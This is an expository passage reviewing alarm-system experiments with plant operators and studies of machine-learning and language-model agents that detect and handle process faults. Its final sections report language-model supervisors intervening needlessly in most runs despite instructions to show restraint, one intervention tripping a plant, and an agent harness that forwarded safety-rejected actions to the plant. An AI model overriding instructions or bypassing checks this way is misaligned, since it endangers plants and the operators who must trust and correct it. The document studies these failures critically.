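Human reliability analysis tries to replace the standard 0.1 with an estimate for a particular task. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). The analyst chooses a general type of task, which comes with a basic error probability. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure or an unfamiliar situation. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies:

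error probability = basic probability × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies by a bracket for each.

Suppose that the basic probability is 0.02 and that time pressure can multiply it by up to 11. If the analyst thinks that 40% of the effect applies, the estimate is:

0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.10

This happens to match the usual credit, but the calculation gives a reason for the figure and points to time pressure as the thing to reduce. If engineers gave operators enough extra time to lower the proportion to 10%, the estimate would fall to 0.04.

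The proportion is a judgement, so one analyst might choose 10% and another 90% for the same control room, giving estimates of 0.04 and 0.20. Choosing a different type of task could change the estimates even more. The method is therefore better for comparing two designs, with the same analyst making the same assumptions, than for proving that a response fails exactly one time in ten.

Counting operators' failures to respond to a critical alarm would take far too long. If a tank overruns once every ten years, its operators will have about three chances to respond in 30 years. Drills provide evidence faster, but a plant would still need many of them. Operators who fail 30% of the time have about a one-in-six chance of passing five drills in a row. To be 95% confident that operators fail no more than one time in ten, a plant would need 29 drills in a row without a failure. The drills would also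 have to include the other alarms and interruptions of a real upset, and be run without operators knowing which alarm was coming.

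## Testing alarm systems with operators in simulators

The most direct way to test whether a new alarm system helps operators is to watch them handle faults with and without it. Researchers do this in simulators, which range from a full control room to a pair of screens on a desk.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a refinery wants to know whether suppressing expected alarms helps operators deal with a compressor trip. If few operators are available, it is usually better for each of them to use both the old and new alarms than to split them into two groups. Operators differ in skill, and if the better ones happened to be in the group with the new alarms, those alarms would look more useful than they are. However, an operator who has just dealt with one compressor trip will find the next one easier. Researchers therefore use different faults of similar difficulty and have half the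 operators start with the old alarms and half with the new.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara and colleagues, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000) describes one of the most thorough tests of this kind, held in a simulated nuclear control room at Halden, Norway. Twelve operators from the Loviisa power station in Finland took part, in six crews of two. They averaged about ten years' control room experience, and the simulator modelled a plant much like their own.

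Specialists prepared 16 scenarios lasting 30 to 45 minutes each. They rated each on eight aspects of difficulty, such as how confusing the symptoms were and how little time the crew had. Half the scenarios were relatively simple, such as a turbine trip, and half were harder, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator.

Before the measured trials, the operators were taught for eight hours at Loviisa, practised for at least two days at Halden, and completed a rehearsal with all the questionnaires. Without this training, a slow response might have been due to unfamiliar screens rather than the alarms. Each crew used the alarm systems in a different order, so no system benefited from always coming last.

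### Measuring what operators do

Measured response time depends on when the timing stops. In the LSU experiments, it stopped when the operator began a corrective action. For one fault in a simulated chemical plant, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, measured how long participants took to switch a valve to manual control, to finish adjusting it, and to clear the low-pressure alarm. Someone who takes control at once but chooses the wrong setting will have a short time for the valve switch but a long one for clearing the alarm.

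Diagnostic accuracy is the share of faults that participants identify correctly, sometimes with partial credit for a nearly correct answer. Researchers often have participants choose from a list of possible causes, which simplifies scoring but makes the task easier than in a plant, where operators aren't given one.

The outcome for the plant matters most. For each scenario, O'Hara and colleagues chose five readings, such as reactor pressure, and ran the simulator according to the procedures to find the best achievable values. They then added up how far each crew's readings differed from those values, giving more weight to the more important readings. But automatic systems also affect the readings, so a crew that did little might still score well.

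The researchers therefore scored the crews' actions as well. An expert listed in advance what a crew should notice and do at each stage of a scenario, then ticked off the items during the trial. The score is the sum over all stages of:

stage's share of the total weight × (weight of completed actions / weight of all actions in the stage)

Suppose finding a leak counts for 40% of the score and isolating it for 60%. A crew that completes three-quarters of the first stage and all of the second gets 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90, or 90 out of 100.

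### Measuring what operators understand

Situation awareness is how well an operator perceives and understands the plant's state and anticipates what comes next. To measure it, the experimenters at Halden paused each trial before the fault began, during the crew's response and after the crew had dealt with it. At each pause, the operators spent three minutes answering short questions about what the plant had been doing, was doing now and would do next. The screens were blank during this time so that the operators could not look up the answers. However, the pause also gives a busy crew three minutes to think, which they would not get in a real upset.

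Researchers can instead ask questions while the simulation keeps running. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, usually did this after about six, eight and twelve minutes. They asked participants which alarm to check first, why an alarm had gone off, and what would change after their action. This avoids pausing the simulation, but the questions can give participants hints. The first question named two alarms and asked which needed attention first, so even a participant who had overlooked both would now look at them. Participants with AI support were also asked some different questions, about the AI's suggestion, so their scores are hard to compare with those of the others.

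The same researchers had participants rate their own awareness with a standard questionnaire, which uses this formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation requires, and supply is how much the person can give. Self-ratings are quick to collect, but people can overrate themselves, as some of the Sasol operators did in the timeline display trials.

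Workload ratings can reveal differences that don't appear in performance scores. Operators may respond equally well with two alarm systems, but if one demands much more effort, its users will have less capacity left to handle another problem. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The Halden operators filled it in during the pauses, so their ratings applied to the work they had just done.

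Eye-tracking glasses record where people look, for how long, and how often they return to the same place. They can show that an operator never looked at the alarm for a rising tank level, which would rule out a problem with diagnosis. A long look is harder to interpret, since the operator may be reading carefully or may be confused. The glasses also measure pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort but responds to emotion too.

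### Three-quarters fewer alarms at Halden

The Halden experiment varied how many alarms the system removed, what it did with them, and how it displayed the rest. One level of reduction removed nuisance alarms, such as status messages, momentary alarms and alarms from equipment that was not running. This left about 50% of the original number. The stronger level also removed redundant alarms, such as a high-level alarm when the high-high alarm was already active, and left about 25%.

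The system either suppressed the removed alarms, so that operators could see them only on request, or moved them to a separate list without a sound. Testing every combination would have taken 15 conditions, so the researchers chose the eight they needed for their main comparisons:

| Display | All alarms | Nuisance alarms removed | Nuisance and redundant alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 alarms on fixed tiles | Tested | Suppressed | Not tested |
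| Key alarms on tiles, plus a list | Tested | Suppressed or in a separate list | Suppressed or in a separate list |
| Key alarms in plant diagrams, plus a list | Not tested | Suppressed | Not tested |

Each crew completed 16 trials, one simple and one hard scenario in each condition, which made 96 trials in all.

The operators strongly preferred fewer alarms. Ten of the 12 ranked the largest reduction first, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Ten preferred suppressing alarms over showing them in a separate list, which they thought could distract them or be mistaken for the main list. They identified no important information that the reduction had removed. But they did not want the alarms deleted, because after a reactor trip they used many of them to check that everything had happened as it should.

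Performance hardly changed. Every crew detected and handled every fault, and the plant scores did not differ significantly in any comparison. The few effects on other measures mostly depended on how hard the scenario was. The crews' action scores, for example, varied with the display:

| Display | Simple scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms on tiles | 88 | 70 |
| Key alarms on tiles, plus a list | 75 | 73 |

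Crews did better with all alarms on tiles in simple scenarios, but not in hard ones. This result is uncertain because the researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, so about one comparison in ten would pass by chance, and they made many comparisons. They warned against relying on any single result for this reason. Alarm suppression was associated with better situation awareness early in a trial and worse awareness later, and the researchers could not explain the early benefit.

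### Why performance hardly changed

O'Hara and colleagues think that the crews compensated. All the alarm systems were well designed and used colour to show priority, even when no alarms had been removed, and the control room had plenty of other information. When alarms became numerous, many operators stopped reading the list and used the tiles. One said that once he recognised a fault, he ignored the alarms and worked from the plant diagrams. Several noticed the reduction in alarms mainly after a disturbance was over, when it could no longer affect their response.

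This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers suggested testing it by repeating part of the study in a conventional control room and adding two conditions, one with no alarm system and one with only the alarm system. If the explanation is right, removing alarms should help more in a control room with poor displays, such as the one at Milford Haven.

They also considered whether the experiment could have missed a real effect. They rejected unsuitable scenarios, poor measures and confounded conditions as causes, but did not discuss the number of crews. Trials by the same crew resemble each other, so 96 trials from six crews provide much less information about crews in general than 96 trials from 96 crews would.

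Suppose that alarm reduction has a moderate benefit, which statisticians often take to be an average improvement of half the standard deviation of the change in score across crews. About 69% of crews would then do better with fewer alarms. A standard paired test on six crews would detect this benefit less than a third of the time, even with the significance cutoff of 0.1. The test would need about 27 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance with six crews, the benefit would have to be large enough for nearly nine crews in ten to improve.

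The Halden results are good evidence that reducing alarms does not greatly improve the performance of trained crews in a well-equipped control room, but the experiments could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The operators' preferences are much clearer than the performance results. A company could reasonably reduce alarms because operators find the work easier, but it should not assume that they will also handle faults better.

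### Warning of alarms before they happen

Students are easier to recruit than nuclear operators, so experiments with students can be larger. In 2014, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested 61 chemical engineering students on a simulated distillation unit with eight alarms (*Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*). Their software predicted alarms and displayed them an average of 28 seconds before they occurred.

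Each student diagnosed six faults, three with the warnings and three without, by choosing a cause from a list. The first fault in each set was for practice, though the students did not know this, and the analysis covered only the other four. A correct diagnosis scored 1, and a wrong cause in the right part of the unit scored 0.5.

| | With warnings | Without warnings | Difference in standard deviations |
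|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds | 0.25 faster |
| Average accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.13 less accurate |

The gain in speed was small but statistically significant, while the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. If the diagnoses are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.16 in the accuracy score to a rise of 0.05, so a large improvement in accuracy is unlikely.

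Adhitya and colleagues suggest that the students reached the same conclusions sooner because the warnings gave them the same information earlier. The students' mouse clicks support this. When a pump began to fail, 17 of the 31 students with warnings opened the graph of the variable that triggered the first alarm, and eight of them did so before the alarm went off.

The average hides a difference between high-scoring and low-scoring students. The 21 with the highest scores were equally accurate with and without warnings, at 0.94, and about 14 seconds faster with them. Among the 20 with the lowest scores, accuracy fell from 0.46 without warnings to 0.29 with them. The researchers formed these groups after seeing the scores, so the difference is tentative and needs testing in another experiment. If confirmed, it would matter for training, because a company might expect early warnings to help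 its weakest operators most.

Over 77% of the students found the warnings helpful. Whether a plant would benefit depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. If a tank overflows ten minutes after its alarm, saving 20 seconds is useful, but an operator who closes the wrong valve could lose several minutes. The experiment ended at the diagnosis, so it did not measure the consequences of wrong ones. The researchers propose a follow-up in which students act on their diagnosis, to measure how long the plant stays in an abnormal state. This measure would reflect both speed and accuracy.

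### Priority colours, on-screen procedures and AI advice

Amazu and colleagues tested several kinds of support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more kind of support than the group before:

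| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The researchers call the change between groups 1 and 2 "alarm rationalization", but the difference on the screen was the colours. The AI software detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and listed a few steps suited to the plant's current state. Participants could follow these steps, the ordinary procedures, or both.

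Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup was slow to start. The third was an alarm flood in which a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a worker out on the plant could repair the cooling, so the participant had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes.

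The 2025 results from Amazu and colleagues cover 87 participants:

| Support added | Two tank faults | Reactor fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Priority colours | Little difference in performance | Fewer failures, and the reactor stayed under control for longer |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response to one fault | No clear benefit |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery in both | No significant improvement in performance |

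The colours helped in the alarm flood although the number of alarms was about the same in both groups. At Halden, by contrast, the number fell sharply and performance hardly changed. The evidence for the colours is moderate, since the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups and would expect one or two to look significant by chance. The longer time under control (p = 0.002) is more convincing than the lower failure rate (p = 0.034). The researchers also report that the group with colours set the cooling less accurately during the flood, but they define accuracy as squared distance from the recommended setting, so it is unclear whether a lower figure is worse.

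AI advice had a much clearer effect on the tank faults, where people reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms. In the flood, the only significant difference was that people with the advice acknowledged more alarms. The researchers conclude that such advice may be of limited use in very demanding situations. They may be right, but everyone met the faults in the same order, so the flood also came last, when people were most tired. It also happened in a part of the plant they had not yet dealt with. With 21 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

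Participants' opinions again did not reliably match their performance. On a five-point scale, people with white alarms rated how well they were helped to tell priorities apart at 2.2 to 2.8, depending on the fault, while the other groups gave ratings of 3.6 to 4.4. The colours were rated about as highly during the tank faults, where they made little difference to performance, as during the flood, where they seem to have helped.

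### Predicting a correct response from the control system's log

Eye trackers and repeated questions are impractical on an ordinary shift, but a DCS already records much of what operators do. Amazu and colleagues therefore tested whether these records could predict a correct response. The candidate predictors were the time to the first control action, the time to the main adjustment, and the numbers of procedures opened, plant diagrams opened, alarms silenced and alarms acknowledged.

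They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measures into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a measure, each b is a weight that the method estimates from past trials, and P is the probability of success. If the only measure is the time to the first action in seconds, with invented weights b₀ = 3 and b₁ = −0.02, someone who acts after 60 seconds has an 86% chance of success, and someone who acts after 150 seconds has a 50% chance. The researchers added and removed measures one at a time to find the most useful combination, then modelled how the chosen measures depend on each other. They report that some measures predicted the outcome.

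Such predictions need care because the "response time" in the reactor fault was the time of the participant's last action before the temperature rose sharply, and failure meant that the reactor became too hot. A short response time therefore partly reflects the failure itself, and a supervisor would learn of it too late to help. The time to the first action is available earlier and would be more useful.

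Counts of acknowledged alarms can also be misleading. In the alarm flood, people with priority colours acknowledged and silenced more alarms than people without them, and did better, although the researchers suggest that acknowledging many alarms may be a sign of missing the critical one.

Workload may be easier to infer from the log. Amazu and colleagues review a study at a Halden facility in which Braarud used speech and system records to classify workload. The best methods were right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% for a single operator. The number of alarms and the amount of interaction with the system were the most informative measures. That accuracy might be enough to prompt a supervisor to ask whether someone needs help, but not to judge how well an operator is coping.

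### Hours of waiting for one alarm

Everyone in these experiments knew that something would soon go wrong. The Halden crews faced 16 disturbances, and the students diagnosed six faults in about half an hour. The alarm floods in the Sasol display trials lasted eight to ten minutes. In a plant, an operator may watch a steady process for most of a shift before the first serious alarm.

Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, tried to reproduce the long wait before an alarm. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 29, none with nuclear experience, each monitored a simulated reactor for four hours. A single alarm condition occurred after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and they had to clear it by following a written procedure. Half could use the internet, phones and books while they waited, and the other half had no such distractions. Everyone also copied down readings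 every half hour and answered a message every 20 minutes.

| Time of alarm | Cleared it, no distractions | Cleared it, distractions available | Total | Time left in the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 92% | 150 minutes |
| 2.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 58% | 90 minutes |
| 3.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 33% | 30 minutes |

Success fell steeply the longer people waited for the alarm, but those with a later alarm also had less time to clear it. Thornburg and colleagues had expected the procedure to take about 20 minutes, but people who succeeded took 51 minutes on average. They acknowledge that the 30-minute limit probably lowered the last group's success rate, but argue that the fall from 92% to 58% still shows an effect of waiting. The time limit may explain part of that fall too, since successful participants with distractions took 68 minutes on average and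 some others may have needed more than 90. With 12 people in each group, the difference between 11 successes and seven could also be due to chance.

The result for distractions is more reliable, because people with and without them had the same time limits. Of the 18 people without distractions, 14 cleared the alarm, compared with eight of the 18 who had them. Across both groups, participants spent 44% of their time looking at something unrelated to the task, and those without phones and books often looked around the room instead. How much attention participants had paid before the alarm did not reliably predict how well they handled it.

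Experienced operators would probably do better than these participants, who had only 10 to 15 minutes of training. The researchers also suspect that confusing procedures added to the variation between participants. But a real shift can last 12 hours and an upset can last longer, and none of these experiments included a handover. At Toledo, the alarm flood began almost 12 hours before the fire and continued through a change of shift, so the night operators had to deal with faults whose history they did not fully know.

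Long tests produce few observations for the time they take. Thornburg and colleagues used 144 hours of participants' time to observe 36 responses, while the Halden crews completed 96 trials in a similar number of operator hours, not counting training. A company could use short trials to choose between alarm designs, then test the best one in a few full-length shifts. Some of those shifts should contain no fault, so that operators cannot assume one will occur, and every operator should have the same time to respond after the alarm.

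## AI that detects, predicts and explains plant faults

An ordinary alarm compares one reading with one setpoint. Machine-learning software, which learns patterns from past data, can monitor hundreds of readings together and may detect a fault before any of them reaches its setpoint. Such software can detect that the plant is behaving unusually, find the likely cause, and recommend or take action, but software that is good at the first task may not be good at the other two.

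Each job also gives the operator a different output. A detector produces a flag, often with a score and the readings that contributed most to it. A diagnosis provides a suspected cause, such as a blocked vent. The operator can accept or reject a recommendation, but software authorized to act may give the operator only a record of its changes.

### Detecting an unusual combination of readings

Process plants have used principal component analysis (PCA) for decades. This statistical method learns which readings normally rise and fall together, such as the flow through a healthy pump and the current its motor draws. Suppose that these two have a correlation of 0.9, and that the flow is now 1.5 standard deviations above its average while the current is 1.5 below. About one reading in seven is that far from average, so neither is remarkable by itself. The combination is:

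departure from the usual pattern = (1.5 − (−1.5)) / √2 = 2.12

normal spread of that departure = √(1 − 0.9) = 0.316

2.12 / 0.316 = 6.7

The pair is 6.7 standard deviations from normal, which almost certainly means that the pump or one of the sensors is faulty.

PCA produces two scores from many readings. T² measures how extreme the plant's state is within its usual patterns, and Q measures how far the readings depart from those patterns. The *OperAItor* framework calculates both from 34 measurements and eight controller outputs in a simulated chemical plant. The controller outputs matter because a controller can mask a fault by compensating for it. If a cooler loses capacity, the temperature may stay on target while the controller keeps opening the cooling valve wider.

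The framework confirms a fault when either score exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples, taken 30 seconds apart. In separate tests, it confirmed a failed pump, a loss of cooling and a faulty pressure sensor within two minutes each. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a vent valve was gradually losing capacity, because the pressure had to change enough to be distinguishable from normal.

Neural networks can learn more complicated patterns. An autoencoder compresses the readings into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the readings from them, while a forecaster predicts the next readings. A large error in either suggests that something is wrong, and the operator gets the same kind of flag.

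A detector cannot find a fault that does not show in its inputs. PCA on the current readings would probably have missed Buncefield's stuck gauge, because the gauge stuck at two-thirds full, which is an ordinary level for a tank. To detect the fault, PCA would also have needed the rate at which the level was changing.

### A budget for false alarms

An engineer has to choose the score at which a detector raises a flag. One approach is to decide first how many false alarms the control room can accept. Suppose that the budget is a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that the detector makes one independent check per second:

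86,400 checks × 0.001 = 86 false flags a day

600 checks × 0.001 = 0.6 false flags every ten minutes

Under the published guidance, an operator should receive on average no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. One detector would produce more than half that many alarms, so two would exceed the limit.

The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector checks. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, used the same 0.1% budget with one check every 30 seconds, which gives about three false alarms a day. A 1% budget would give 29. One neural detector in that study produced about one score for every 20 from the others, so the same percentage would give fewer false alarms. A plant needs both the false-positive rate and the number of checks from a supplier to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

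Software can also merge consecutive flags into one alert, or wait for several flags in a row before alerting anyone. How much this helps depends on whether false flags come singly or in runs. The table gives false alerts per day for one check per second. In the right-hand column, each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another:

| Rule | Independent checks | False flags in runs |
|---|---|---|
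| Every flag is an alert | 86 | 86 |
| Merge consecutive flags | 86 | 9 |
| Alert only after three flags in a row | One in about 32 years | 7 |

Merging adjacent flags into one alert barely reduces false alerts when checks are independent, because two false flags are rarely adjacent. When false flags come in runs averaging ten, merging removes nine-tenths of the alerts. The three-in-a-row rule, a delay timer that raises an alert only after three consecutive flags, removes nearly all independent false flags but leaves most of the runs, which real plant data tend to produce.

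An engineer could also merge flags less than ten minutes apart into one alert, which would reduce 86 independent flags to about 47 alerts. But a real fault starting soon after a false flag would then produce no new alert.

With one real fault a week, even nine false alerts a day means about 60 false ones for each real one.

### Detection on simulated and real plants

Researchers test many detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, because companies rarely publish their own data. Blakely compared 11 detectors on this simulator and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The study was about cyberattacks, and the disturbances in both processes were artificial.

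The table covers the seven disturbances that both processes shared, at the second-lowest of four levels of severity. It counts those in which the best detector of each type flagged at least half of the disturbed samples within the 0.1% budget:

| Type of detector | Simulator | Real facility |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics, including PCA | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Neural networks | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
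| Models of how readings depend on each other | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Models of cause and effect | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Detection rates fell very unevenly. The best classical detectors still flagged every disturbed sample in five cases, while the neural networks never flagged more than 12%. Every detector completely missed one of the disturbances on both processes. A plain limit alarm raised no false alarms but detected almost nothing at this severity.

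These rates are percentages of samples, not of disturbances, so a detector with a low rate can still catch a disturbance. An hour-long disturbance covers 120 samples. A detector that flags 12% of them produces about 14 flags, which an operator might well notice because a normal hour averages 0.12. A detector that flags 1% produces about one, which looks just like one of the day's three false alarms.

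The detectors' ranking carried over better than their detection rates, but about 22% of the pairs still swapped order at the 0.1% budget. A simulator may therefore help an engineer shortlist detectors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many faults a detector will catch in the plant.

The real false-alarm rate could also be higher than 0.1%, because Blakely set the thresholds on data used to train the detectors. And 96% of the labelled segments of the facility's record were steady operation, with no start-ups or shutdowns, when operators often need the most help. Blakely expects that more flexible models might do better during these transitions, but did not test this.

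The problem is not confined to cyberattacks. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 methods on ordinary faults in a small distillation plant, such as clogging, overheating and operating errors. They used the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) with the share of anomalies detected:

F1 = 2 × PPV × share detected / (PPV + share detected)

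The average was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no method did better than 0.718. Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that real faults usually develop gradually, controllers partly hide them, and the real sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. The simulator also seems too easy, since they cite work in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) reports a similar gap, describing "very poor results" when methods from the simulator were applied to data from a real distillation plant.

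A detector can also have a respectable F1 score and still raise more alarms than any control room would accept. Suppose a detector has a PPV of 0.53 and detects 53% of anomalous readings, in data where a quarter of readings are anomalous, as in one of the pilot plant's test sets. It would falsely flag about 16% of normal readings. At one check every 30 seconds, that is roughly 450 false flags per day of normal operation.

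The best methods differed between the two studies. The best neural methods in the distillation study averaged 0.624 and the best classical ones 0.562, but neural networks did worst at the sodium facility. Hartung and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, while Blakely gave each detector one fixed configuration and applied a much stricter limit on false alarms. Either difference could explain the reversal. Engineers choosing a method for a plant should test several on the plant's own records, at an alarm rate its operators can accept.

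### Finding the cause

The simplest way to diagnose a fault is to rank the readings by their contribution to the PCA scores. This shows the operator where to look, but the reading that has changed most may be a long way from the fault. The next step is to compare the unusual readings, active alarms, failed pumps and overstretched controllers with a catalogue of faults and their symptoms.

*OperAItor* compares a fixed matching rule with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, using the same evidence and catalogue. In 20 simulated scenarios, the rule ranked a true fault first 14 times, GPT-5 nano 15 times and GPT-5 mini 18 times. All three included a true fault in their top three suggestions in every scenario. Half of the scenarios involved more than one fault, and in those, naming one was enough.

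A shortlist of three possible faults is probably more useful to an operator than a single diagnosis that is wrong in up to 30% of cases. Most of the errors came from faults that look alike at first, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads too low. The framework prompts the language model to list the evidence for and against each possible fault, and the checks an operator could make to tell them apart. A second pressure gauge, for example, would show whether the vent or the sensor was at fault.

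Diagnoses can also change during an upset. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models that reason at length before answering. The main model, Claude Sonnet-5, gave a correct first diagnosis in 10 of 39 runs and a correct final diagnosis in 26. In 22 runs, it reached a correct diagnosis and kept it. Another model, GLM-5.2, changed its diagnosis an average of 2.6 times per run. An operator who acted on Claude Sonnet-5's first diagnosis would usually have been looking for the wrong fault, but waiting for the final one might have left too little time to respond.

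Both systems chose from a fixed list of faults. If the plant develops an unlisted fault, the software can at best choose the nearest match, much like software that compares an alarm flood with past ones.

### Letting a language model choose the response

In the systems researchers have tested, language models work in a layer above the ordinary controllers. A model can choose from a set of permitted actions, such as changing a setpoint or starting a standby pump, and other software checks the choice before it takes effect.

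*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) combines AI agents with a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the plant. One agent proposes an action, the twin simulates it, a program checks the result, and another agent revises the proposal if the check fails. The paper tests this on one fault, a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing unit, for which the right response was to increase the pump's power.

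GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions correctly when it had a plain-English description of the plant, 14 with engineering drawings and 12 with the simulator's code. It needed one to six revisions. In the design, a safety system takes over if the agents cannot find a valid action, but the published steps of the test program send the rejected action to the plant once the revisions run out. This was harmless in a simulation, but it would defeat the purpose of the check in a real plant.

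*OperAItor* covers a wider range of faults and compares several ways of checking an action. A second call to the same model can review the proposal, a digital twin can simulate the next 30 minutes, or fixed rules can verify the evidence, authority and procedure behind it. Without any intervention, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With AI agents, the numbers of stops were:

| Model | No check | Second opinion | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
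|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For three of the models, most of the improvement came from taking any action, and the checks made little difference. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The fixed rules clearly helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, possibly because filling in the required form led it to a usable action. The checks mattered more in another set of runs, where GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes. The plant stopped nine times with no check, 11 times with a second opinion and five times with either the digital twin or the fixed rules.

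The comparison with no intervention makes the agents look better than they would in a control room. Several scenarios were simple pump failures with a standby pump available. An operator would normally start the standby pump, and a few lines of ordinary control logic could also do it.

Like people in an upset, the agents sometimes relieved one part of the process at the expense of another, as the operators at Toledo did when they sent naphtha to the gas plant. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The drum drained faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. In further trials, models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a draining drum even when given information about its level.

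Another weakness of the test is that the simulated plant was paused while the AI was deciding. Mistral 7B with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision. One of the pump failures stops the plant 6.9 minutes after it begins, so there would have been almost no time left to start the standby pump, even if the software had detected the failure immediately. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds, which would have left enough time.

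### Acting when no action is needed

Alhazmi made a tougher comparison. The language models ran above basic controllers on a version of the Tennessee Eastman process, and competed with full conventional control and with a supervisor that followed nine fixed rules. Each run simulated 48 hours. In 15 of the 39 runs the disturbance would correct itself, so the right decision was to do nothing:

| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Average production (m³) |
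|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The language models and the conventional controls both prevented nearly all the trips, but the plant produced 6% to 14% more under the conventional controls. Although the models were told to show restraint and had an exact forecast of the next six hours, they intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, and one of these interventions shut the plant down.

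Needless recommendations from an AI adviser create the same problem as false alarms. If 99 of every 100 disturbances in a plant correct themselves, and the adviser recommends action in two-thirds of those, the operator receives 66 needless recommendations for each disturbance that needs action. An operator who learned to ignore the recommendations would behave much like the people in the cry-wolf experiments.

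Simulating each action in advance did not solve the problem. Each simulation covered six hours and one action, but the trips followed a series of actions that each seemed harmless. In one run, the plant tripped more than 12 hours after the first of five changes.

The model's performance also depended heavily on the information it was given. At first, the plant summary it received listed targets for product composition but not how far the product was from them. In one scenario the model left the product 13.6 percentage points from its target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. Operators have the same difficulty when a screen shows only readings and they have to do the arithmetic themselves.

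These three studies did not include human operators, so they cannot show how operators would perform compared with the models, or how well operators and models would work together. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, AI advice helped the human participants with the simpler faults but did not clearly help them in the alarm flood.

### Announcements of autonomous control rooms

Suppliers are already promoting such products. In June 2026 Honeywell announced Experion Cognition, a control system in which AI agents make recommendations and automate some decisions. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the company demonstrated it at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. A Honeywell executive said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The announcement also describes the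 project as a proof of concept with "potential" to improve efficiency and reliability. Borouge plans more work before deciding where else to use it.

In September 2026, ControlRooms announced four AI agents for troubleshooting. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* repeats the company's claim that the agents find anomalies before conventional alarms do, with fewer false positives. To judge this claim, a plant would need the number of false alerts per operator per day, the share of real faults missed, and the delay in detecting the rest, all measured on its own data.

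Honeywell expects its system to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced people run a plant as well as veterans. That could make it harder to take over when the AI reaches its limits, because one person would have more equipment to understand and less practice in handling it. Operators may have to take over often. In a small pilot by Alhazmi, a cautious rule limiting when an AI could intervene cut the time it managed the plant from 100% to 41% and left the rest to an operator.

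### When a prediction should be an alarm

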